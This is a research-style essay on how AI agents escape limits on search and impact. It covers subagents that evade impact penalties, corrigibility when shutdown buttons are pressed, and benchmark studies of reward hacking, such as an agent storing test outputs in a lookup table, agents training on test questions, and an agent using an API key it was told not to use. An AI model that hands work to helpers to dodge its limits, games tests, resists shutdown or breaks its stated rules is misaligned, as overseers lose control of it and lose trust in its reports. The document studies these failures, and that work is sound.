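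The ticket machine can show how large this effect might be. Let each ticket stand for a plan, and suppose the best 0.2% of plans hand the thinking to a helper that the penalty doesn't cover. If each ticket costs 0.02, the agent accepts any plan scoring above 0.8, so it picks a delegating plan 1% of the time (0.002/0.2). If each ticket costs 0.0002, it does so 10% of the time. If tickets are free, it keeps drawing until it finds a delegating plan.

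A 1% chance is small for one decision, but an agent makes many. If the chance is the same at every step and the steps are independent, the probability that the agent has escaped by step $n$ is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

The probability reaches about 63% after 100 steps and more than 99% after 500. To keep it below 5% over 100 steps, the chance at each step would have to be about one in 2,000.

A single complete escape ends the protection, because the agent then has no reason to search mildly at the next step. Partial escapes can make further escapes more likely. In the ticket example, an escape that lowers the penalty from 0.02 to 0.0002 raises the chance of another escape at each step from 1% to 10%. Kinniment warns that such cycles could cause sudden changes in behaviour when someone adjusts the penalty's strength or when the agent comes to expect larger rewards.

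The argument also assumes that the agent rarely comes across a way to delegate. But running a script is one of the first plans a coding agent would consider, and a penalty on thinking makes that plan more attractive, since a short script takes less reasoning than working through the problem. If half of the good-enough plans launch a sweep, the agent will probably launch one within a step or two. Kinniment did not expect a straightforward version of the proposal to produce stable mildness in real agents, but thought the general direction was worth exploring.

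### Charging for influence

An impact penalty lowers an agent's score when it changes the world or becomes more able to change it. To calculate the penalty, the designer needs a baseline (what would have happened otherwise) and a way to measure the difference from it.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses some auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve every auxiliary goal after taking the action, and how well it could do so after standing still for one step. It pays for any difference, whether its ability went up or down:

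$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ after that action. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. An agent that acquires a thousand processors becomes better at many goals, so it receives a large penalty. An agent that breaks a machine is also penalized, because it becomes worse at every goal that needs the machine.

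Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate into a corner where it couldn't be retrieved, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An agent that had the penalty and planned nine steps ahead avoided all three. A simpler version that compared only single steps still disabled the switch. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough, which suggests that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. But these agents could only move in four directions or stand still, so the experiments couldn't show what an agent would do if it could build a helper.

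### How a subagent keeps the penalty low

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) showed that such an agent could avoid much of the penalty. Each $Q_i$ measures what the agent itself could achieve, which a helper's abilities may not affect.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid wants to reach a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, so the penalty depends on how quickly the agent could get there. The agent can build a second robot from parts lying next to it:

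1. The agent assembles the helper without legs. It could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so it pays nothing.
2. It programs the helper to wait for two turns and then follow whatever policy the agent has chosen for it.
3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. The agent could still walk to the red button without interference, so again it pays nothing.
4. From then on, the agent stands still. The penalty compares its action with standing still, so it stays at zero however powerful the helper becomes.

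A different baseline closes part of this loophole. Suppose the penalty compares the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, and applies only to gains in ability. The agent starts eight steps from the red button. A direct corridor leads to the blue button in nine turns but passes closer to the red button, so the agent must take a winding 28-turn route to avoid the penalty. A helper can use the corridor without triggering the penalty, which depends only on the agent's own distance from the red button, and the agent is still eight steps away. The helper is worthwhile if building it takes fewer than 19 turns.

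Under this baseline, the helper still faces some restrictions. It can't step onto the red button, because the agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. It also can't be fully obedient, because if the agent could order the helper onto the red button as it passed, the agent's own ability would have grown and the penalty would apply. The agent therefore has an incentive to give up some control over its helper, which is the opposite of what most people would want. The baseline weakens the penalty from a rule against gaining the power to do something to a rule against doing it.

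The part of the penalty that applies to lost ability is more robust. If the agent gives its only legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized. It can build a helper without this penalty only if it keeps its own legs or keeps the helper under its command. Subagents therefore let an agent become stronger than the penalty permits, but not weaker, even though the penalty is meant to limit power.

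Armstrong compared this penalty with two others. The "twenty billion questions" measure, from Armstrong and Levinstein's work on low impact, tracks a very long list of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Relative reachability penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach situations that it otherwise could have. The table gives the results when the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted.

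| Measure | What it penalizes | Result with a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Changes to a long list of facts | Holds, because a helper's changes count too |
| Relative reachability | Loss of the agent's ability to reach situations | Holds |
| Attainable utility preservation | Gain or loss of the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals | Limit on losses holds, limit on gains mostly fails |

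Relative reachability also fails if the baseline is the agent standing still for one step, because the agent can then escape the penalty by standing still. Even when an agent can't use subagents to evade the penalty, it may still be a poor limit on power. Naiff and Goel point out that a sufficiently powerful agent could change a great deal while keeping its own options open.

Armstrong argues that, without a subagent, an agent can still evade any penalty based on what it could do in the future by restricting its own future actions. For example, if the robot makes itself unable to turn while walking, it can go straight down the short corridor, because it can no longer turn towards the red button. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a person to do the work instead.

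One commenter concluded that robust penalties would need rules about responsibility, like those people use to decide whether parents are responsible for a vase their child breaks. Turner, replying under Armstrong's post, called responsibility a "red herring" and said there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments. Turner accepted that the loophole was real but considered it a flaw in how the penalty measured power, which a better design might fix.

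Turner proposed replacing the auxiliary goals with the agent's main goal. A helper that kept this penalty at zero would have to stop the agent from getting any better at its main goal, so there would seem to be little reason to build one. Armstrong answered that the agent could program the helper so that, at every turn, continuing to build it had the same expected value as doing nothing. Once the helper was running, the agent could do nothing and incur no penalty. Turner agreed that the comparison with doing nothing was the next weak point, but doubted that the problem was insurmountable, partly because earlier objections had been fixable. That record is a reason for more research, but it isn't evidence that any existing version survives delegation.

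### Agent-relative and total limits

Charging an agent for its thinking and charging it for its influence have the same weakness, which is that both charges are agent-relative. Let $x_0$ be the amount of some quantity, such as computation, that the agent uses, and let $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ be the amounts its helpers use. The two kinds of limit are then

$$\text{agent-relative: } x_0 \le L \qquad\qquad \text{total: } x_0 + x_1 + \cdots + x_k \le L$$

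Moving work from the agent to a helper reduces $x_0$ but leaves the total unchanged if the helper is no more efficient. The agent-relative limit therefore allows any amount of work as long as something else does it. An agent-relative rule can still work if it sets a minimum instead of a maximum. That is why the penalty for losing ability still worked in Armstrong's example, since an independent helper can't restore an ability the agent has given away.

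A penalty on total computation applies to every ticket, whether the player or the ticket machine draws it. If the machine uses as much computation per ticket as the player does, the penalty is again 0.02 per ticket, so the player stops at 0.8 and no longer gains anything by delegating.

But if the tool really is a hundred times more efficient, a penalty on total computation would still allow a threshold of 0.98 and an average of 50 tickets. That's fine if the purpose is to save computing time, but a limit meant to keep a score reliable should penalize each ticket instead.

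Influence is harder to add up. A designer could measure what the agent and its helpers could achieve together, but would then have to decide what counts as a helper. Armstrong imagines replacing the second robot with a boulder that the agent sends rolling down the corridor. A boulder has no goals, so asking where it could go with a different goal makes no sense. But if the designer leaves boulders out, the agent could use a robot with a fixed program, which is equally unable to change course.

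The other approach, used by twenty billion questions, measures changes in the world and so requires no list of helpers. But the agent could build an extremely powerful helper and incur almost no penalty until the helper acted. Like other low-impact rules, this approach would also do little about the engineer's sweep.

### What a total limit costs

A total limit can also penalize things nobody wanted to discourage. Kinniment notes that it is hard to make an agent responsible for the thinking it delegates without also making it responsible for all future human thinking. For example, if the penalty counts the hour an engineer spends checking the agent's classifier, the agent scores better when the engineer doesn't check. It then has a reason to make its results look as though they don't need checking.

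Impact penalties have a similar problem. A commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping attainable utility preservation's comparison with standing still, so that the agent could no longer avoid the penalty by doing nothing. The agent would then have an incentive to prevent people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. Turner replied that the incentive arises only if the agent can observe the whole state of the world, and that otherwise the change seemed like a decent idea.

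One of the grid-world experiments shows this kind of interference. Turner and colleagues tested a version of their agent that used the starting state as its baseline, so any later change in its abilities counted against it, whatever the cause. This agent blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person as part of the factory's normal work. The versions with other baselines let the pallet pass.

The penalty also discourages useful computation. Kinniment expects that a real penalty would apply to carrying out a plan as well as choosing it, though in theory it could apply only to the choosing. The engineer's agent would then be penalized for training the final classifier and running tests on it, so it might choose a smaller model or skip some tests. A penalty strong enough to make the search mild could therefore make the result worse for reasons unrelated to the search.

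Penalizing the agent only for work that wouldn't have happened without it fails in the earlier case of two agents about to launch the same sweep. A simpler compromise is to count all work done with the machines and data assigned to the task. This excludes most human thinking, but it also misses any work the agent arranges elsewhere.

### Stoppable and unstoppable helpers

A total measure also has gaps if it counts the wrong things. Holtman (2020) shows this with a simulated car factory in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The paper is about corrigibility, which means that an agent doesn't resist when authorized people correct it or switch it off. The agent running the factory gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At some point people press a button to end petrol production, and after that the agent loses 2 points for each petrol car. The agent can use some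 of its capacity to lobby for a delay in the button press.

At one step, the agent can build a second assembly line, which makes only petrol cars and has a subagent in charge. The agent can choose between a subagent that stops when it receives a signal and one that never stops, at the same price. An unstoppable line makes ten petrol cars per step, so it costs the agent 20 per step after the button press. Holtman simulated four versions of the agent:

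| Version | Lobbies to delay the button press | Subagent it builds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximizer | Yes | Stoppable |
| Fully compensated for the button press | No | Either kind |
| Fully compensated, with an extra penalty | No | Stoppable |
| 90% compensated | A little | Stoppable |

The compensation gives the agent the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. This removes the agent's reason to lobby, but also its reason to care what the second line does after the press. The extra penalty applies in any situation from which an agent with the post-button goals couldn't reach a minimum score. An unstoppable line would lead to such a situation, so the agent avoids building one.

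The reward is a total measure that counts petrol cars no matter who builds them, so it covers the second line. But it counts only finished cars, so if the subagent makes petrol engines instead, none of the four versions has a reason to make the subagent stoppable.

Holtman expects that capable agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents anyway, because they may need to give them different work later. Holtman relies on this incentive to meet the requirement that subagents obey shutdown commands. This expectation is plausible for an agent in an unpredictable world. But Armstrong's robot gains by giving up control, so an impact penalty could remove the incentive.

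A penalty for every unstoppable subagent the agent creates would be more direct, but it requires definitions of "created by the agent" and "stopped". Holtman gives the example of a hobby club that the agent starts and subsidizes, where people build petrol engines for fun. After the button press, the agent would probably end the subsidy. Whether the agent should also disband the club, or stop the members from continuing with their own money, is less clear. Holtman suggests using something like property rights to mark the boundary, so the agent would have to stop only what happens in the parts of the world it owns.

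Later work extends corrigibility to helpers but still depends on these definitions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives an agent the reward it would have received by refusing all corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them, so that it gains nothing by preventing corrections. To cover helpers, Hudson adds a penalty for creating any agent that isn't corrigible or wouldn't pass corrigibility on. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents.

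*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five separate objectives in strict order, including a low-impact objective based on attainable utility preservation. It proves a bound on the probability of safety violations, provided the agent has learned each objective accurately and plans well. The bound also applies to agents that create other agents. The proof covers the objectives only as their designers define them, so it would rule out Armstrong's helper only if the low-impact objective counted what the helper could do.

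Hudson leaves a full definition of agent-creating actions to future work and suggests approximating them as actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would cover an agent that trains its own successor but miss an ordinary search program, which can optimize without a neural network.

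## What happens when coding agents run searches and sweeps

Ordinary search programs are often better than language models at finding good numerical settings, so a coding agent trying to raise a score has a practical reason to use one for the search. Several experiments from 2026 measure this advantage. Others show that a longer search can raise the score without improving the result.

### Why an agent would delegate the search

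*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on autoresearch, Karpathy's system for improving the training code of a small language model. The score was bits per byte on validation text, which measures how badly the model predicts text it didn't train on, so lower is better. Each method got 24 hours of training time on one graphics processor, with five minutes per trial, and ran three times with different random seeds. Every run started from a configuration that scored about 0.991.

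Eight of the methods could change only 14 settings, such as the model's depth, batch size and learning rates. The ninth had a language model rewrite the training script freely. Two of the classical search programs, TPE and CMA-ES, did especially well. TPE compares the settings of good and bad trials and proposes settings more typical of the good ones. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes that distribution towards the settings that scored well.

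| Method | What it could change | Best score (mean of three runs) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (a hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur with a 27-billion-parameter open model | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
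| Agent with the open model | Any training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with the open model | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

CMA-ES and TPE clearly beat the language models that were limited to the 14 settings. The agent in the last row almost never ran out of memory, but it stayed close to its starting point and did worse than random search. Two other language-model methods explored widely but lost 48% and 61% of their trials to memory errors. That is about as many as random search lost, even though the language models could see which earlier trials had failed.

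The evidence against agents that edit code is weaker. With Claude Opus 4.6, the code-editing agent averaged 0.9770 and TPE averaged 0.9768. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, and with only three runs each, the two are tied.

The best result came from Centaur, which combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, but on 30% of trials a language model is given the proposal and CMA-ES's internal state, and can replace the proposal with its own, which it nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates on the result either way. In one trial that set a new best, the language model used background knowledge that CMA-ES lacks. It changed a batch size from 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose an attention pattern that saves memory. But when the open model controlled 80% of the trials, Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone.

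Ferreira and colleagues studied a single task, and none of their language models could use tools. A coding agent can use tools, so it doesn't have to choose between its own judgement and TPE. It can write a script that calls TPE, then edit whatever TPE can't change.

One reason language models need help from optimization tools is that they search greedily, according to *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026). Three models had 50 trials to minimize each of several hundred functions without knowing what the functions were. On functions with many low points, where heading for the nearest one is good enough, the models beat CMA-ES on an average of 82 problems out of 100. They lost to it on 60 of 100 problems drawn from physical systems, where good solutions are isolated, and on 35 of 48 problems with five variables. In a separate test, the models saw ten random points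 and had to propose five more. Their next proposal was always closest to the best point so far, and asking them to act as Bayesian optimizers didn't make them less greedy.

Some developers now design agents to delegate optimization. Sara, the agent in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, leaves the numerical search to a Bayesian optimizer but can narrow the range of settings or change the search strategy partway through. In its developers' experiments, Sara did substantially better than Centaur.

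In newer results, classical search does not always have the advantage. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) kept Karpathy's setup but replaced its single score with nine goals, such as using the fewest parameters or the least memory while still meeting a minimum standard of prediction. Each method had up to 100 experiments per goal. TPE finished last, behind six agent systems that used Claude Opus 5. It could vary only preset settings, while the agents could redesign the model. When the goal was the fewest parameters, TPE cut the model from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, but the best agent system got to 13.2 million. One of the agents' ideas was to apply the same block of weights eight times instead of storing eight different blocks.

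Agents therefore do better than search programs at redesigning a program, but worse at tuning it. More hardware also gives an agent more reason to delegate. With 16 processors, SkyPilot's agent could use grids to see how settings interact, and it once tested six model widths at the same time before concentrating on the best.

### Fitting noise and exploiting a wrong test

These comparisons mostly rank methods by how much they improve a score, but a better score can mislead in two ways. The search may have fitted noise, so the winner happens to suit the particular tests used. Or the search may have exploited a test that wouldn't measure what people want even with unlimited examples.

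Let $s_T$ be a program's score on the tests that the search used, $s_P$ its average score on an endless supply of fresh tests of the same kind, and $v$ its score on what people care about. The total error is then

$$s_T - v = \underbrace{(s_T - s_P)}_{\text{fitting noise}} + \underbrace{(s_P - v)}_{\text{wrong test}}$$

The engineer's classifier scored 86% on the validation examples but is right on only 82% of similar mail outside that set, because the sweep fitted noise that raised the score by 4 points. Suppose all the validation examples date from last year, and the classifier is right on only 75% of this year's mail. The validation score is then too high by another 7 points. Testing on fresh examples from last year would reveal the 4-point error but not the 7-point one.

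The two errors also have different remedies. Using four times as many validation examples roughly halves the error from noise, and theory can bound that error using the number of candidates, but neither the extra examples nor the bound helps if the test is wrong. A held-out gap is the score on tests the agent could optimize against minus the score on tests it never saw. It measures only fitted noise if the unseen tests are the same kind as the others, and both errors if they are closer to real use.

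*Auto-Research Arena* shows how a search can optimize for the wrong test without any cheating. The searches trained each candidate for ten minutes. Chen and colleagues later retrained six of the winning programs for an hour, and all six finished behind the program that the searches had started from. One winner reached in 30 minutes a score that took the original about 48 minutes, but the original overtook it after about 51 minutes. The winner's learning rate had fallen almost to its minimum by minute 27, so it improved little after that. The winner really was faster in short runs, which were all the searches tested, but ten-minute results are a poor guide for someone who plans to train for an hour.

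### Ten thousand experiments on one task

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) asked whether agents do more than adjust numerical settings. Two agents, one using Claude Opus and the other Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to build a classifier that recognizes collisions in dashcam videos. They could choose from six pretrained models for extracting features from the video, five kinds of network for processing those features over time, and many numerical settings.

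The agents proposed three to five configurations at a time, and the system automatically tried variations on the promising ones. These sweeps made up 7.6% of the experiments but 13.0% of the top 100. Still, four of the five best configurations came directly from the agents.

Li's main evidence is that architecture (the choice of feature extractor and network) explained 94% of the variation in scores among 838 experiments, and numerical settings explained the other 6%. When Li gave every architecture equal weight, the share explained by architecture fell to 50%, which is still large.

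This shows that architecture mattered, but not that the agents were good at choosing it. If an agent picked architectures at random, and some were much worse than others, architecture would still explain most of the variation. Much of the effect also came from the choice of whether to use V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained on video. All of the top 100 experiments used it, and among the experiments that used it, the choice of network explained only 3.5% of the variation.

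A comparison with random search is a more direct test of the agents' skill. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks collisions above other clips) was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. But the agents could see the results of thousands of earlier experiments, while random search started without any. Both figures exceed the 0.9245 that Li gives as the best score of the whole campaign, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The agents did more than tune numbers. They even combined three feature extractors, which the original list of options didn't include. But it is less certain how much better their choices were than random ones.

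The campaign also shows how long an automated search can run against a broken evaluation. Because of a data leak, the system scored 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set. Two other bugs made the system ignore the settings for the loss function and for one of the network's layers. A sweep over a setting the code ignores compares identical programs, so any winner is due to chance. Li reports that people had to find these bugs, because the agents could see the configurations they wrote but couldn't check what the code did with them. The fixes produced sudden jumps in the best score and accounted for most of the improvement over the full campaign.

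Even a correct evaluation would have been noisy. The dataset has 1,500 videos, and Li used a tenth of them to validate thousands of experiments. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points on 150 examples, while the top two configurations differ by 0.4 points of average precision. The two measures aren't the same, and comparing programs on the same videos cancels some of the luck, but a lead of 0.4 points is still weak evidence that one program is better. The correlation between the validation and test rankings was 0.71, so validation scores were useful but not a reliable way to identify the best program.

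### Longer searches on SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures whether agents that pass the tests they can see have built software that works. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, whose reference solution has about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests check combinations of those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test does both in one query. The reference solutions pass all the visible and held-out tests.

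In each run, a coding agent wrote the code and an outer search decided which version to work on next. Zhao and colleagues tried three outer searches:

- AIDE grows a tree of versions and expands the one with the highest visible score.
- Linear improves a single version repeatedly and returns the last one.
- Autoresearch also follows a single line, but keeps the version with the highest visible score so far.

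People set up these searches, but an agent could write any of them as a short script.

Most combinations of agent and search passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out results were much worse. None of the searches was safest for every agent. Claude Code's held-out gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. For Codex, Autoresearch produced the largest gap and AIDE the best held-out score, but for OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, AIDE produced the largest gap.

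The gap also grew with the size of the program, by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the paper's abstract and 27 according to its body. The body specifies that this figure is for the 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

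Longer searches didn't remove the gap. Zhao and colleagues measured it at every step, and the average over the middle half of runs never fell to zero. That average rose late in the search for Codex and Claude Code and was flatter for Autoresearch. The 90th percentile of the gap stayed high throughout and often increased.

An earlier version of the study, included as an appendix to the paper, used 100-step searches on two other benchmarks. On KernelBench, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was each program's speed in isolation, and the real measure was how fast a whole model trained with it, so the main risk was that the test measured the wrong thing. On ALE-Bench, the visible score used a limited set of problem instances and the real measure used a full hidden suite, so the main risk was fitting noise in the limited set. The visible score improved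 but the real measure did not in 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs.

On KernelBench, the gap between visible and real success rates grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100, which is the clearest evidence here that more search makes the problem worse. However, a program counts as reward hacking in these figures if it runs faster in isolation but leaves the model's training speed unchanged, so some of the growth may come from harmless but useless speedups.

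### Gaming or unfinished work

SpecBench calls the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it could be unfinished work. An agent that has written all the parts of a database but not connected them has done much of what the specification requires, and it would pass the visible tests without trying to game them.

Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, and their findings support this objection. Deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had built the features separately and they failed when a test combined them. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, and Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. Less capable models also had larger gaps between visible and held-out test results, as one would expect if combining the features is difficult.

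Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features. This cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent could already do that work, but the visible tests had not rewarded it. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. If the agents had lacked only the right incentive, the extra tests should have helped more consistently.

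A gap between SpecBench's visible and held-out tests can also appear without any search against the visible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision, using a different and much larger set of tests, and nobody had optimized it for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The gap of 14.5 points arose mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to optimization for the other test suite, which contains only valid programs, and they may be right.

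The visible score is no more trustworthy if the objection is right. An engineer who relies on it will ship a broken database whether the agent cheated or wasn't able to build a working one. But the cause matters when deciding whether to limit the search. If the program is only unfinished, more search might complete it, and a limit would do harm.

Wahi recommends reporting the proxy score and the independent score separately, along with how much the gap between them has changed since the start. Suppose a program's score rises from 60% to 95% on visible tests and from 50% to 70% on held-out ones. The gap has grown from 10 points to 25, but the program has improved. A held-out score that falls while the visible score rises is a stronger sign of over-optimization.

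In one of Codex's attempts at the C compiler, for example, an early version was a genuine compiler of about 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For another version, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version looked up each input and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and AIDE selected it because of its higher visible score.

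The lookup table did not arise by chance, but fresh tests of single features would have exposed it at once, just as they would expose fitted noise. The disconnected database would probably have passed those tests, because they measure the wrong thing. Limiting Codex's reasoning would not have changed AIDE's rule for choosing between versions, and that rule was enough to select the table once it existed.

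### How AIRA2 kept improving

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem in agents that enter machine-learning competitions. Earlier agents had chosen their final entry by validation score. Choosing by test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, and the agents' results tended to get worse as they searched longer. Researchers had attributed this to overfitting.

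AIRA2 runs up to eight agents in parallel, each with its own graphics processor. They repeatedly modify or combine earlier programs, favouring those that scored well. In the older arrangement, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced for comparison, each agent chose its own validation data and reported its own score. They made three changes:

1. They split the labelled data once, at random, and used the same split for every candidate. The agents train on 80%, the search uses 10% to score candidates, and another 10% is for choosing the final program.
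2. They moved scoring out of the agents' hands. A separate process runs each program, and the agents see the score but not the correct answers.
3. They kept the data for the final choice out of the search entirely.

The test used 30 past competitions and measured the share of human entrants that the agent would have beaten. With the older evaluation, AIRA2 averaged 56.8% after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72, so two more days of searching gained nothing. With the new evaluation, it averaged 71.8% after 24 hours and 76.0% after 72. (Hambardzumyan and colleagues put the benefit at 13.0 and 18.4 points, although these averages differ by 15.0 and 19.7.)

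They then checked whether the search was still overfitting. If it were, choosing the final program by the same data that guided the search should have given worse test results over time. Instead, the results kept improving, and choosing by the untouched data made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from unreliable evaluation rather than from agents memorizing the data. They add that real overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

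Hambardzumyan and colleagues' explanation covers both fitting noise and using a wrong test. When every candidate uses a different validation split, some get an easy one, and a search that keeps the highest score will fit noise by selecting those candidates. A fixed split makes the comparison fairer. But they also found evaluation code with bugs that gave a perfect score regardless of the data. A wrong test like this stops the search, because no correctly scored program can beat a perfect score. The older arrangement also let agents game the scores they reported. The comparison introduced all three changes together, so it can't show how much each of them helped.

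The engineer could borrow part of this method by setting aside another 1,000 examples and scoring only the sweep's winner on them. It would probably score close to 82%, which would correct the overestimate. But if the script scored all 1,000 configurations on the new examples and kept the best, the winner would again score about 86%.

AIRA2's protocol is much less useful when the test is wrong. Its final measure was the competition's metric on more data from the same competition, so the experiment had no separate goal that the search could fail to meet. If the engineer's examples all came from last year, a fixed split and hidden answers would not reduce the 7-point error.

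## Agents that train or direct other models

A sweep produces only a configuration and a score, but an agent can also train a language model or start a subagent, and these can take actions of their own. Suppose the engineer's agent trains a small language model to tune spam filters. That model can write and launch its own sweeps, and the engineer might keep it after the session ends and run it every month on new mail.

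The engineer's request gave the agent the five-attempt limit. The tuning model never receives that request, so it will follow the limit only if the agent passes it on. A limit on total evaluations could cover the whole session, but the tuning model may run its largest sweep weeks later, when nobody is counting evaluations.

### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can post-train other models, which means turning a base model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. Each agent received one of four small base models, one of seven benchmarks on which to improve it, internet access, and ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct calls to software tools).

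The agents got no starter code or training data and could choose any method. The rules prohibited them from training on the benchmark's test questions, changing the evaluation code, or using a different model from the one provided. A language model checked each run for violations, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

At publication, the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, had a weighted average score of 23.2%, while the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt contained a few worked examples, so much of the agents' improvement may come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Most agents stopped well before the ten hours were up, so time was not the main obstacle. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench*, from ICML 2026, keeps the ten-hour limit on one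 H100 and reports 27.9% for the best agent and the same 51.1% for the official versions. Developers have since released stronger models, so both agent scores probably understate what agents can do now.

Agents did much better on some narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to a score of 89% on the function-calling benchmark, while Google's own tuned version scored 67%. The comparison is uneven because the agent tuned the model for this one test, while Google tuned its version for many uses. The same agent often trained on the benchmark's test questions, which a public dataset labels as training data. The 89% run evidently passed the check for violations, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the check can miss some.

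Other agents broke the rules more openly. Some loaded test questions as training data or copied them into scripts as "synthetic" examples. One gave up on its own training and submitted the developer's tuned model. An audit of the newer agents found 23 cases of training on test material, 12 of them in the 84 runs by Opus 4.6. Rank and colleagues see this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That's possible, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no violations.

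Submitting the developer's model also evades the limit on computation. Official post-training can take thousands of processor-hours, but an agent can download the result in a few minutes. The ten-hour limit covers training on the agent's own processor, not optimization done elsewhere.

### How a limit might reach a helper

An agent can pass a limit to a helper through instructions, copied weights, or training data and rewards.

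The simplest way for an agent to pass on a limit is to write it, for example "at most five attempts", in the message that starts a subagent. But the agent may leave it out, and if its own limit isn't reflectively stable, it has no particular reason to include the rule. The agent may also lose track of the rule. Rank and colleagues gave some agents an OpenAI access key for scoring and told them not to use it for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to use the key to generate training data. Around hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it used the key for that anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could see.

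When helpers start their own helpers, the rule is more likely to be lost with each handoff. If each agent passes it on 95% of the time, it survives ten handoffs only about 60% of the time.

Training can also override an instruction that is still in the model's prompt. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open-weight models by reinforcement learning on programming problems. A model earned reward when its program passed the tests, but the testing software had three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. In one experiment, the prompt described these weaknesses, and some versions of the prompt prohibited exploiting them. The prohibitions delayed and reduced the exploitation but didn't prevent it.

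A limit can also pass to a subagent through copied weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. A subagent that runs on the same model as the main agent starts with the same trained habits, such as a general tendency to follow rules. But the engineer's five-attempt rule is in the main agent's conversation, and the subagent may start with a separate conversation that doesn't include it.

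The habits also depend on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents running on one model cheated on 7% of tasks when they worked alone, but 94% cheated when they saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. An agent often can't rely on copied weights, because the models it trains or directs aren't copies of it. Examples are the base models in PostTrainBench and the cheaper models that Willison's Claude Code uses as subagents.

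When an agent trains another model, it has to build the limit into that model largely through the training data and the reward. Agents in PostTrainBench relied mostly on supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate examples. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, always as a second stage, and their rewards checked only whether the answer was correct. Such a reward is the same whether the model tried one approach or a thousand, so it doesn't teach the model to limit its search.

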